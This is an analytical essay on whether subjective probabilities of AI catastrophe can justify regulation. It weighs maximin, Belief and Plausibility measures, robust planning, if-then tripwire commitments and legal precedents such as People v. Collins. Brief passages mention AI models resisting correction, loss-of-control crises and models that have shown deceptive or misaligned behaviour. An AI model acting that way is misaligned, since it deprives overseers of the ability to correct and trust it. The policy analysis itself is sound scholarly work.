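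Tokson is right if the principle gives every reasonable objector a veto, because few environmental or financial rules would survive. But the principle could require only that the state give reasons the public can examine and dispute. Most existing regulation meets that standard, while a bare "10 per cent" from a respected scientist does not. A regulator could meet it by publishing the test results, accidents and arguments that worry the scientist, and using those to justify restrictions on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about the people whom AI companies may be endangering without their consent, who could equally demand reasons for being left unprotected.

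### Who bears the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their probabilities, and that their opponents have no matching duty. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the burden of proof on the other side. He writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that with so much at stake we need "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". When evidence is scarce, the choice of who bears the burden nearly decides the case, so each side has to defend its choice on other grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to liberty and the drawbacks of restrictions, and Bengio appeals to the size of the possible loss.

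The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, technology we can't be confident of surviving is enough to justify precaution. But a critic who rejects subjective probabilities will also reject the 1 per cent figure.

If the estimates are unreliable, so are confident claims that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and Hickman asked "by how much?" They can argue that a policy raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as drivers know that fog makes a road more dangerous without knowing how many crashes there are. But that doesn't support their claim that restrictions are unnecessary, which implies that the risk is low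 enough to leave alone.

The AI Futures Project objects to acting as if something is certainly safe because one is very uncertain about it. It compares this attitude with that of some commentators in early 2020, who said there was "no evidence" that Covid-19 would cause a pandemic because predicting one required assumptions. Covid is a convenient example, as *Challenger* was for Price, because the danger turned out to be real. The group acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

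The sceptics have also made predictions. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit, and points out that the best forecasting methods have improved several times since the 1980s.

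### What the critics would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's effect on jobs or military spending on AI. These forecasts can be checked while they still matter, so forecasters can build a relevant track record. The events need to be defined carefully, though. Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They also want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and they tell governments to ignore surveys that only average researchers' guesses. They argue that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

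They returned to the subject in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper calls an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it guards against undemonstrated harms, burdens people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that such measures need a stronger justification, but that precaution is sometimes warranted. They regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and export controls on chips as modest. They would rather spend money on resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find security flaws or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work best against people who misuse AI. The AI Futures Project had already objected that defensive AI offers no protection if it is also misaligned.

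Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate drew a new round of criticism in September 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. She also gave his deadline as 2030, when he had said "within the next decade", which makes his forecast far more alarming. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that when Anthropic's head of alignment science gives a percentage, the public takes it as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

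Other critics doubted that even a reliable number would be very useful. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. He objects that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. Harford describes a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but the company could not have decided what to build from it alone.

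The Cosmos Institute would replace p(doom) with claims that experiments can refute, such as a prediction that models above a certain level of ability will resist correction. It suggests that governments fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap measures they can reverse, and set thresholds for observable harm, much as they already pay for pandemic preparedness without agreeing on the probability of the next pandemic.

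## The case for acting without a single probability

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, and lawyers, economists and risk analysts have developed several methods for finding them. People who favour these methods agree that nobody can defend a single probability of AI catastrophe, but deny that this is a reason to wait.

### Deciding under deep uncertainty

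Deep uncertainty is the lack of an agreed basis for assigning probabilities. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. John Maynard Keynes gave the examples of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. He separates pure uncertainty, where people can say nothing about a probability, from bounded uncertainty, where they can give a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent. He thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation.

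Waiting for better information sometimes helps, but people can also die in the meantime, and an agency that lacks information can't work out whether the delay is worth it. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of AI*, add that AI's benefits are just as uncertain as its dangers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report from the free-market think tank AEI, therefore favours rules for particular uses of AI and redress for people who are harmed. That could work for a faulty medical chatbot, but redress would be impossible after extinction.

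Some lawyers reject the idea of deep uncertainty. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls it incoherent for policymakers, arguing that every decision, including a decision to do nothing, implies a probability. Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and that this doesn't make the dogs well informed. Sunstein's argument is stronger. An official's choice may show which probabilities would make it sensible, but that gives her no reason to think the true probability is one of them.

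### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. With the first, you will either receive $100 or be shot. With the second, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would be wise to take the second.

Suppose a regulator doesn't know whether a new kind of AI model is dangerous, but can estimate, in billions of dollars, what society would gain or lose under each policy.

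| Policy | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | −1,000 |
| Compulsory testing | 90 | −50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin she chooses the ban, because its worst outcome is 0. She gives up a possible gain of 90 to avoid a possible loss of 50, and would do the same even if the model were almost certainly harmless.

The political philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, thought it suited only situations where the person choosing can't assign probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond what the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for regulators, and added that the threat has to be realistic. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified. Sunstein remarks that the crops example now looks badly dated, which should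 caution anyone who applies the rule to a new technology.

Tokson applies maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, to AI. He argues that adopting a rule that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until someone can quantify the costs and benefits. AI fits two of Rawls's conditions for using maximin fairly well, since the probabilities are unknown and extinction is unacceptable. It fits the third less well, because that condition requires people to care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and they care a great deal about the medicines and wealth that AI might bring.

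Arbel and colleagues have several answers to this. Regulation need not mean a ban, and many of AI's benefits come with harms, such as growth that puts people out of work. Human life is already so valuable, they argue, that avoiding extinction may be worth giving up enormous gains, and later generations could still choose to develop AI faster. If an asteroid or a lethal pandemic threatened and AI could help, governments could relax the rules. They acknowledge that there might be too little time by then to develop the AI, but say this can't justify having no regulation. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how strict regulation should be.

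The main objection to maximin is that regulation has worst cases too. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, an article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein complained that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". A ban might deprive people of an AI that could have stopped a deadly pandemic. If so, the worst outcome of the ban is also extinction, which means that the zeros in the table are wrong and maximin gives no reason to prefer a ban to no rule. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that no policy on pandemics completely rules out the worst case, so an official who follows maximin can't tell which precautions to take or how much to spend.

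Supporters can reply that some worst cases are too far-fetched to count, but they then need a way to decide which ones, and Phillips-Robins points out that this reintroduces probabilities. Tokson himself cites a survey to support his claim that the danger is substantial. He says most AI experts in it put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more.

Maximin could also bankrupt a government. Sunstein imagines a society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it paid to eliminate them one by one, it might have nothing left for a serious danger known to have a 90 per cent chance of happening.

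Arbel and colleagues cite Sunstein in support, but he favors maximin only in some situations. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify eliminating the worst case. Another is a "fat-tailed" danger, in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The last is Knightian uncertainty. In a 2024 article, he argues that the rule makes most sense under such uncertainty when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the two offer similar gains, and following the rule doesn't sacrifice too much.

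By these standards, the regulator in the example has a good case for testing but a poor one for a ban. Testing costs 10 if the model is harmless and saves 950 if it is dangerous. Moving from testing to a ban costs another 90 if the model is harmless and saves only another 50 if it is dangerous. However, Sunstein accepts strong protective measures when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

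### Belief and Plausibility

Other researchers would still ask experts for probabilities, but for more than one. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

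You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are blank, so up to four could have stars, and he calls this 4/6 Plausibility. If you have to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

Lohn describes an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1, written [C, N, I]. C is her certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it won't, and I is her ignorance.

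**Belief = C**

**Plausibility = 1 − N**

**Probability = C / (C + N)**

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| First expert: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second expert: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Both experts would answer "25 per cent" if asked for their p(doom). The first thinks she knows everything relevant and that only chance remains. A policymaker who trusts her can put 0.25 into the expected-loss test and has little reason to pay for more research. The second expert has almost no evidence either way. If she learned enough to move just one percentage point of her triplet from ignorance to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it would become [0.001, 0.013, 0.986] and her probability would fall to 7 per cent. A policymaker who hears this has good reason to fund research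 and to prefer reversible measures.

The shared figure of 25 per cent depends on Lohn's formula, which leaves ignorance out. For the die, using it means assuming that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones. Someone who split the unknown share evenly between the two outcomes would give a star a probability of 5/12, and would put the second expert's probability of catastrophe at almost 50 per cent.

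Lohn also uses triplets to look for the source of a disagreement. In one study, a group of people worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. He shows that the two groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, and disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. He thinks their Beliefs probably differ too, based on the reasons they gave, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

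Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 per cent certain. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and combining their judgments gives a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1.

Now suppose they both assign all their remaining weight to no catastrophe. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility both equal 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

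Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like averaging. For these two experts, it gives about 0.17, four times the result of Dempster's rule. AI experts read much of the same research, so pooling will often suit them better. Lohn accepts that the variety of methods and their sometimes paradoxical results are "an important shortcoming".

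He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have less practice with them. His hope that high Plausibility might motivate stronger policy is more worrying, because a disaster about which nobody has any evidence has a Plausibility of 1. A high figure may therefore only reflect how little people know. His practical advice, which avoids most of these problems, is that policymakers should keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side, that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't.

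### Probability ranges and robust policies

Sometimes a regulator needs only a range of possible benefits to make a decision. Sunstein describes a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting even though nobody can say where in that range the true benefit lies. He calls this breakeven analysis.

The same reasoning works for the AI model in the earlier table. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected results are:

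**No rule: 100 − 1,100p**

**Compulsory testing: 90 − 140p**

**Ban: 0**

Testing is the best option whenever *p* is between about 1 and 64 per cent. An official who says 2 per cent and another who says 60 can therefore both support testing without first agreeing on the probability. Someone who thinks the probability is one in a million would still prefer no rule.

The agreement depends on how well testing works. If tests miss most dangerous models, so that the loss is 800 instead of 50, testing is the best option only for probabilities between about 5 and 10 per cent.

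Robust decision-making applies this idea to many possible futures. Analysts try each policy in all of them, look for the conditions in which it fails, and search for a policy that does tolerably well across the range. In the table, testing has tolerable results in both columns, although having no rule is better for a harmless model and a ban is better for a dangerous one. Planners have used such methods for American defence and Dutch flood protection.

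*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains why preparing for the most likely disaster can fail. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. The researchers looked for the abilities a government would need in many different AI crises. Their method covers a government's own readiness, which is easier to justify than restrictions on companies.

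The researchers considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, and looked for scenarios covering all eight combinations. They then rated whether government capabilities would be usable, effective and safe for third parties in each scenario. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every decision rule they tried except one, which counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing an AI system already in use.

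If this pattern held up, governments could start preparing before they agreed on how likely each crisis was or how much risk to accept. But this was only a pilot, in which the team itself rated 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, each at most twice.

### If-then rules

An if-then rule imposes a duty on developers once an AI system has a particular ability. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer waits until they are. In his main example, the trigger, or "tripwire", is a model that can guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer must then make sure that determined users can't get this advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire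 Capabilities for AI* (2024) later proposed six possible triggers.

People who disagree about p(doom) can accept the same rule if it requires safeguards only when tests show that a model is dangerous, so a regulator doesn't have to decide who is right. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect safeguards soon, while those who expect none for decades will think that companies are agreeing to little more than running tests.

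The regulator still has to know when a model has reached the trigger. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, but they can give them similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism and see whether access to the model helps. They can start with easier tests, such as biology questions, since a model that fails these is unlikely to be a good adviser. Models sometimes do better with different prompts or extra tools, so the Carnegie Endowment paper suggests acting when a model comes near the trigger. The paper also says the approach doesn't suit harms that build up through many small incidents.

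Anthropic's experience shows how difficult this can be. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pausing if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Karnofsky, who had joined the company and led the rewrite, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

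In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models had not crossed the more serious thresholds, because crossing one would have obliged Anthropic to stop or slow down while its competitors carried on. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He was defending a change he had led, but his admission about pressure is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Anthropic.

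Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now consists largely of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and reports on risk. A law that bound every company would remove some of the pressure from competitors, but legislators would still have to settle the old dispute about the burden of proof. They would have to decide what a company must do in the grey zone, where tests show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous.

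### Judgement in scenarios and triggers

None of these methods eliminates subjective judgement. In robust decision-making, much of that judgement lies in choosing the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a set used by America's emergency management agency involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting plans towards it. They tried to avoid a similar skew in their own scenarios by fixing the features in advance. But when several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, they chose the more severe one, and they acknowledge that their collection suits a future of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

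They gave no scenario extra weight, to avoid relying on predictions. But counting the share of scenarios in which something helps means weighting every scenario equally, so adding three near-copies of one crisis would favour whatever helps in that crisis. Sunstein calls it "essentially arbitrary" to treat possibilities as equally likely just because nobody knows their probabilities. Equal weights are similarly arbitrary, although anyone can see them and try others.

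If-then rules depend on the choice of trigger. In the weapons example, a model reaches the trigger if it gives an attacker a "substantial chance" of success, which could mean more than 10 per cent, according to a footnote in the Carnegie Endowment paper. The rule therefore still relies on a probability, but a much better one than p(doom), because researchers can run experiments that bear on it. Experiments can't show whether 10 per cent is the right threshold, or how much of a burden to place on a company whose model crosses it.

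People can also change their minds about a trigger after a model reaches it. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical rule, written in 2020, that required a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. AI models have since done that, and the post concludes that companies should pause. Another reader could conclude that the trigger would have been too sensitive. To choose between these views, people have to judge how dangerous the behaviour is, which the trigger was supposed to settle in advance.

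Moving the judgement is still worthwhile, because people can object to a particular scenario or trigger more easily than to a bare "10 per cent". These methods are most useful for measures that people with very different estimates can support, and less useful for the most drastic ones. In the example of the AI model, a regulator choosing between testing and a ban still has to decide whether the probability of danger is above 64 per cent.

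## Whether probability alone can prove a case in court

*Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak 2018) describes legal probabilism as the view that probability theory can explain the standards for legal decisions. In its simplest form, a claimant wins a civil case if her claim is more than 50 per cent likely to be true, and a jury convicts if the probability of guilt passes a much higher threshold, such as 95 per cent. A regulator who bans an AI model because she thinks it more than 64 per cent likely to be dangerous is following roughly the same kind of rule. Judges have mostly refused to reason this way. Some of their reasons apply only to trials, but others apply to anyone who restricts people because of an estimate.

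### People v. Collins

In June 1964 someone knocked down Juanita Brooks in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Brooks saw a young woman with blonde hair running away. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, a married couple who owned a yellow Lincoln. According to the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968), the identification was weak. Brooks could not identify Janet, the neighbour had been unsure about Malcolm at a police line-up, and witnesses disagreed about whether he still had a beard on the day of the robbery.

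The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor, who explained that the probability of several independent events all happening is the product of their separate probabilities (the product rule). The prosecutor then told him what frequencies to assume for six traits. *A Conversation About Collins* (Fairley and Mosteller, 1974) reproduces the list.

| Trait | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
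| Man with moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Girl with ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Girl with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplied together, these give 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor invited the jurors to infer that there was only one chance in 12 million that the Collinses were innocent, and added that the true figure was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both. Malcolm appealed, and the court reversed his conviction.

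Nobody had offered any evidence for the six frequencies, and the instructor admitted he couldn't say how common yellow cars were. The traits also weren't independent. Most men with beards have moustaches too, so multiplying 1 in 4 by 1 in 10 could make men with both look four times rarer than they were. A blonde white woman with a Black man is an interracial couple, so the last trait largely repeated the others.

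Fairley and Mosteller suggest a more charitable reading, in which each frequency applies only to couples who already have the traits listed below it in the table. Perhaps 1 in 1,000 couples in cars were interracial, 1 in 10 of those included a Black man with a beard, 1 in 3 of those included a blonde woman, and so on. Multiplying the frequencies would then be correct, but the prosecutor would still have needed evidence for each one.

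The prosecutor also treated the rarity of a match as the probability of innocence, an error now known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The figure of 1 in 12 million was, at best, the chance that a couple picked at random would fit the description. If 24 million couples could have been in the area, about two would fit, and no one could tell from the description alone which of them was guilty.

The court also calculated how likely it was that a second couple fitted the description. If *p* is the probability that a random couple matches and *N* is the number of couples who might have been there, the probability of more than one match, given that there is at least one, is:

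**[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹] / [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]**

The numerator is the chance of two or more matches, and the denominator is the chance of at least one. With *p* at 1 in 12 million and *N* at 12 million, there is a 37 per cent chance of no match, a 37 per cent chance of exactly one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The witnesses had seen one such couple, so the court ruled out the case with no match, which leaves 63 per cent. Dividing 26 by 63, using the unrounded figures, gives just under 42 per cent, which the court reported as 41.

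Fairley and Mosteller point out that this answer assumes *N* is about 12 million, though the court said nobody could determine *N*. If only 250,000 couples could have been there, the chance of a second match falls to about 1 per cent. A well-supported figure of 1 in 12 million would then have been powerful evidence against the Collinses, so the lack of evidence for the frequencies was a bigger problem than the possible second couple. Fairley and Mosteller think the prosecutor could have counted cars and people near the scene, and they imagine a survey that put the frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Among 250,000 couples, that would mean an average of 2.5 to 25 matches.

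### Bayes' theorem for jurors

In 1970 the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley proposed a way for jurors to use such figures properly. An expert would show them how to use Bayes' theorem to combine a statistic with the suspicion they already have from other evidence. In their example, a woman has been stabbed to death, her boyfriend quarrelled violently with her the night before, and the knife has a palm print like his. The table gives the resulting probability that he used the knife to kill her.

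| How common such prints are | Earlier suspicion 1% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 40% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 77% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.7% | 99.96% |

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor who had drafted much of the *Collins* opinion as a law clerk, attacked the proposal a year later. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, accepted that probability applies to single past events and that Bayes' theorem is correct. He objected to using it in front of a jury, for these reasons:

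1. Jurors can't reliably turn a suspicion into a number. Whether someone says 0.33 or 0.43 may be pure chance, but the theorem turns that guess into an exact-looking answer.
2. One hard statistic may overwhelm vaguer evidence. Jurors who hear that 98 per cent of the heroin in the country is illegally imported may give too little weight to what they learn about the defendant's own heroin.
3. People leave out what they can't easily count, such as the chance that someone framed the defendant.
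4. Numbers draw attention to the wrong questions. A palm print may help to show who held the knife, but says nothing about whether he meant to kill.
5. Pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose a robbery took 15 minutes some time between 3:00 and 3:30. Seeing the suspect half a mile away at 3:10 makes him look guiltier, and so does seeing him there at 3:20, but the two sightings together prove that he is innocent.
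6. Jurors would have to put a probability on guilt before hearing the whole case, which conflicts with the presumption of innocence.
7. A jury that convicts at 95 per cent announces that it is willing to take a one in 20 chance of punishing an innocent person. Tribe thought this much worse than making some mistakes while trying to avoid them all.
8. The public may not understand the verdicts. If three independent pieces of evidence would each raise a 1 per cent suspicion to 10 per cent, together they raise it to 93 per cent, which many people would find baffling.

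Tribe tested the third objection on the palm-print example. Finkelstein and Fairley had assumed that a guilty boyfriend would certainly leave a print and that an innocent one's print could match only by coincidence. Tribe allowed a 10 per cent chance that a guilty man would leave no matching print, perhaps because he wore gloves, and a 10 per cent chance that someone had framed an innocent one. If the boyfriend was 25 per cent likely to be guilty before the print was considered, and one person in 1,000 has such a print, these changes lowered the probability of guilt from 99.7 to 75 per cent. The result now depended much more on Tribe's two guesses than on the rarity of the print, which was the only figure anyone had measured.

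This example also shows a benefit of mathematics, since Tribe found the mistake by writing out the formula. He acknowledged this and said he objected to the formal use of mathematics at trial. Jurors who rely on intuition might also forget about gloves, and nobody could tell that they had.

Experiments can test whether numbers overwhelm jurors. Saks and Kidd, in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* (1980), thought mathematical tools might reduce mistakes. Thompson and Schumann (1987) reviewed the debate and found that some commentators feared jurors gave statistics too much weight, while others thought jurors gave them too little. Most American jurisdictions admitted figures on how common a trait was and trusted jurors to weigh them sensibly.

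### R v Adams

In the 1990s, an English jury tried using the Bayesian method in *Regina v Adams*, a rape case. The defendant's DNA matched a sample from the crime, but he didn't fit the victim's description and she had not picked him out. The DNA evidence suggested an innocent person had only a 1 in 200 million chance of matching. According to Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?*, his lawyers feared this figure would overwhelm the evidence in his favour. The statistician Peter Donnelly (2007) describes trying to explain Bayes' theorem to the judge and jury.

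Suppose a juror starts by thinking that each of 100,000 men is equally likely to be guilty, and decides that the evidence in the defendant's favour, including the victim's doubts, divides the odds of guilt by 20. The odds are then 1 to 2 million. A DNA match with a 1 in 200 million chance of coincidence raises them to 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent. If the chance of coincidence were 1 in 2 million, the odds would be even. The method lets the juror give the victim's doubts some weight, and shows how much the result depends on the DNA figure.

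The jury convicted the defendant. In 1996 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal and ordered a retrial, but said that Bayes' theorem "plunges the Jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". It said jurors should instead use common sense and their knowledge of the world. The defence tried the method again at the retrial, and the second jury also convicted him. The Court of Appeal dismissed a further appeal and condemned the method more strongly.

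The ruling left jurors with a figure of 1 in 200 million and no formal way to weigh it against the other evidence. The judges had a point about the complexity of Bayes' theorem, but jurors who find the theorem hard won't find the figure any easier to handle without it. Tribe had been more willing to let defendants use mathematics than to let prosecutors use it, because several of his objections were about protecting the accused.

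### Naked statistical evidence

The statistics in *Collins* and *Adams* described traits that linked a particular suspect to the crime, whereas naked statistical evidence shows only how common something is in a group. Ross, a philosopher, says a case rests on purely statistical evidence when only statistics support one of the claims the law requires someone to prove.

The usual starting point is *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, which Massachusetts' highest court decided in 1945. The claimant couldn't identify the bus that had caused her accident, but Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run buses on that street. The court agreed that the "mathematical chances somewhat favor" her claim but said that this was not enough. Tribe notes that she presented no statistics. Later writers added them in a hypothetical case, in which a blue bus injures someone in a town where one company runs 80 per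 cent of the blue buses.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a purer example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and they sue a spectator about whom they know nothing else. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1 per cent, which is enough to win under the simplest form of legal probabilism. The organisers could win the same case against every spectator and collect a thousand more entrance fees, though only 501 people hadn't paid.

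Few people think the spectator should have to pay. But courts often accept testimony from eyewitnesses who may be right only 70 or 80 per cent of the time, so a low probability can't fully explain that judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* calls such puzzles a key challenge to the view.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that eyewitness testimony differs from statistical evidence in what causes it. An eyewitness says she saw the company's bus because it was there, but the accident did not cause the company to own 80 per cent of the town's buses. This distinction fits most people's intuitions about trials, but it can't apply directly to forecasts, because a future event cannot cause evidence today. The closest equivalent would be evidence of a dangerous process that has already begun, such as the O-ring damage that worried the *Challenger* engineers.

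David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher based their explanation on sensitivity, meaning that the evidence would probably have been different had the claim been false. A reliable eyewitness would probably have given a different account if another company's bus had caused the accident, but the market share would have been the same. They connected sensitivity to incentives. If a court can make a spectator pay because of what the rest of the crowd did, he is liable whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one.

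Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think courts compare competing explanations of the evidence. The 80 per cent figure doesn't explain how this accident happened, and neither does a head count at the rodeo. Their account resembles what judges do in practice, but the best available explanation may still be poor, so a court also needs to know when to reject every explanation.

All three approaches have a drawback. If a company with an 80 per cent share causes 80 of every 100 unexplained accidents, a court that always finds for the company will be wrong 80 times, and one that always finds against it 20 times. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that epistemic reasons other than accuracy don't straightforwardly show that statistics are insufficient. Someone who prefers sensitive evidence has to explain why it is worth the extra mistakes.

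Tribe offered an explanation that a probabilist can accept. If a claimant brings only a market-share figure and doesn't say why she found nothing better, the court has reason to suspect that better evidence would have hurt her case. The probability that the company's bus was responsible may then be below 50 per cent. Tribe also argued that if market share were enough, claimants would in practice stop looking for other evidence, and a company with four-fifths of the buses would pay for all the unexplained accidents, however carefully its drivers drove.

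Edward Cheng (2013) still relied on probability but proposed rethinking the burden of proof. One way is to ask how far the evidence favours one side's account over the other's, without requiring a probability above 50 per cent. The head count at the rodeo is just as likely whether or not this spectator paid, so its likelihood ratio is 1. It can affect a court's starting odds, as Tribe had also noticed, but can't shift them afterwards. A court that considered only shifts in the odds would reject the organisers' claim.

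Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan (2019) also answered objections to legal probabilism, arguing that probabilists can separate how probable a claim is from what evidence courts should allow. A court could accept that the spectator probably didn't pay and still refuse to decide on that basis, because of how such a rule would affect people's behaviour. This reply fits the rodeo case better than Tribe's argument about missing evidence, since the organisers in Cohen's example had no more evidence to find.

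### Past facts and future chances

English judges have objected to percentages for another reason. *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a fire at a recycling centre in 2005. The trial judge had narrowed the possible causes to a cigarette dropped by Michael Nulty, an electrical engineer working there alone, or a spark from a disused cable that was still live. Neither seemed likely in itself, but the judge thought the spark much less likely and blamed the cigarette.

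The council's lawyer argued that if only two causes are possible, the more likely one must have a probability above 50 per cent. Lord Justice Toulson, who gave the judgment, called this approach "intrinsically unsound". He relied partly on the case of the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm water. The trial judge had rejected the insurers' theory of wear and tear, and so accepted the owners' theory that a submarine had hit the ship, although he thought it extremely improbable. The House of Lords overturned his decision in 1985, because a judge may also find that neither side has proved its theory.

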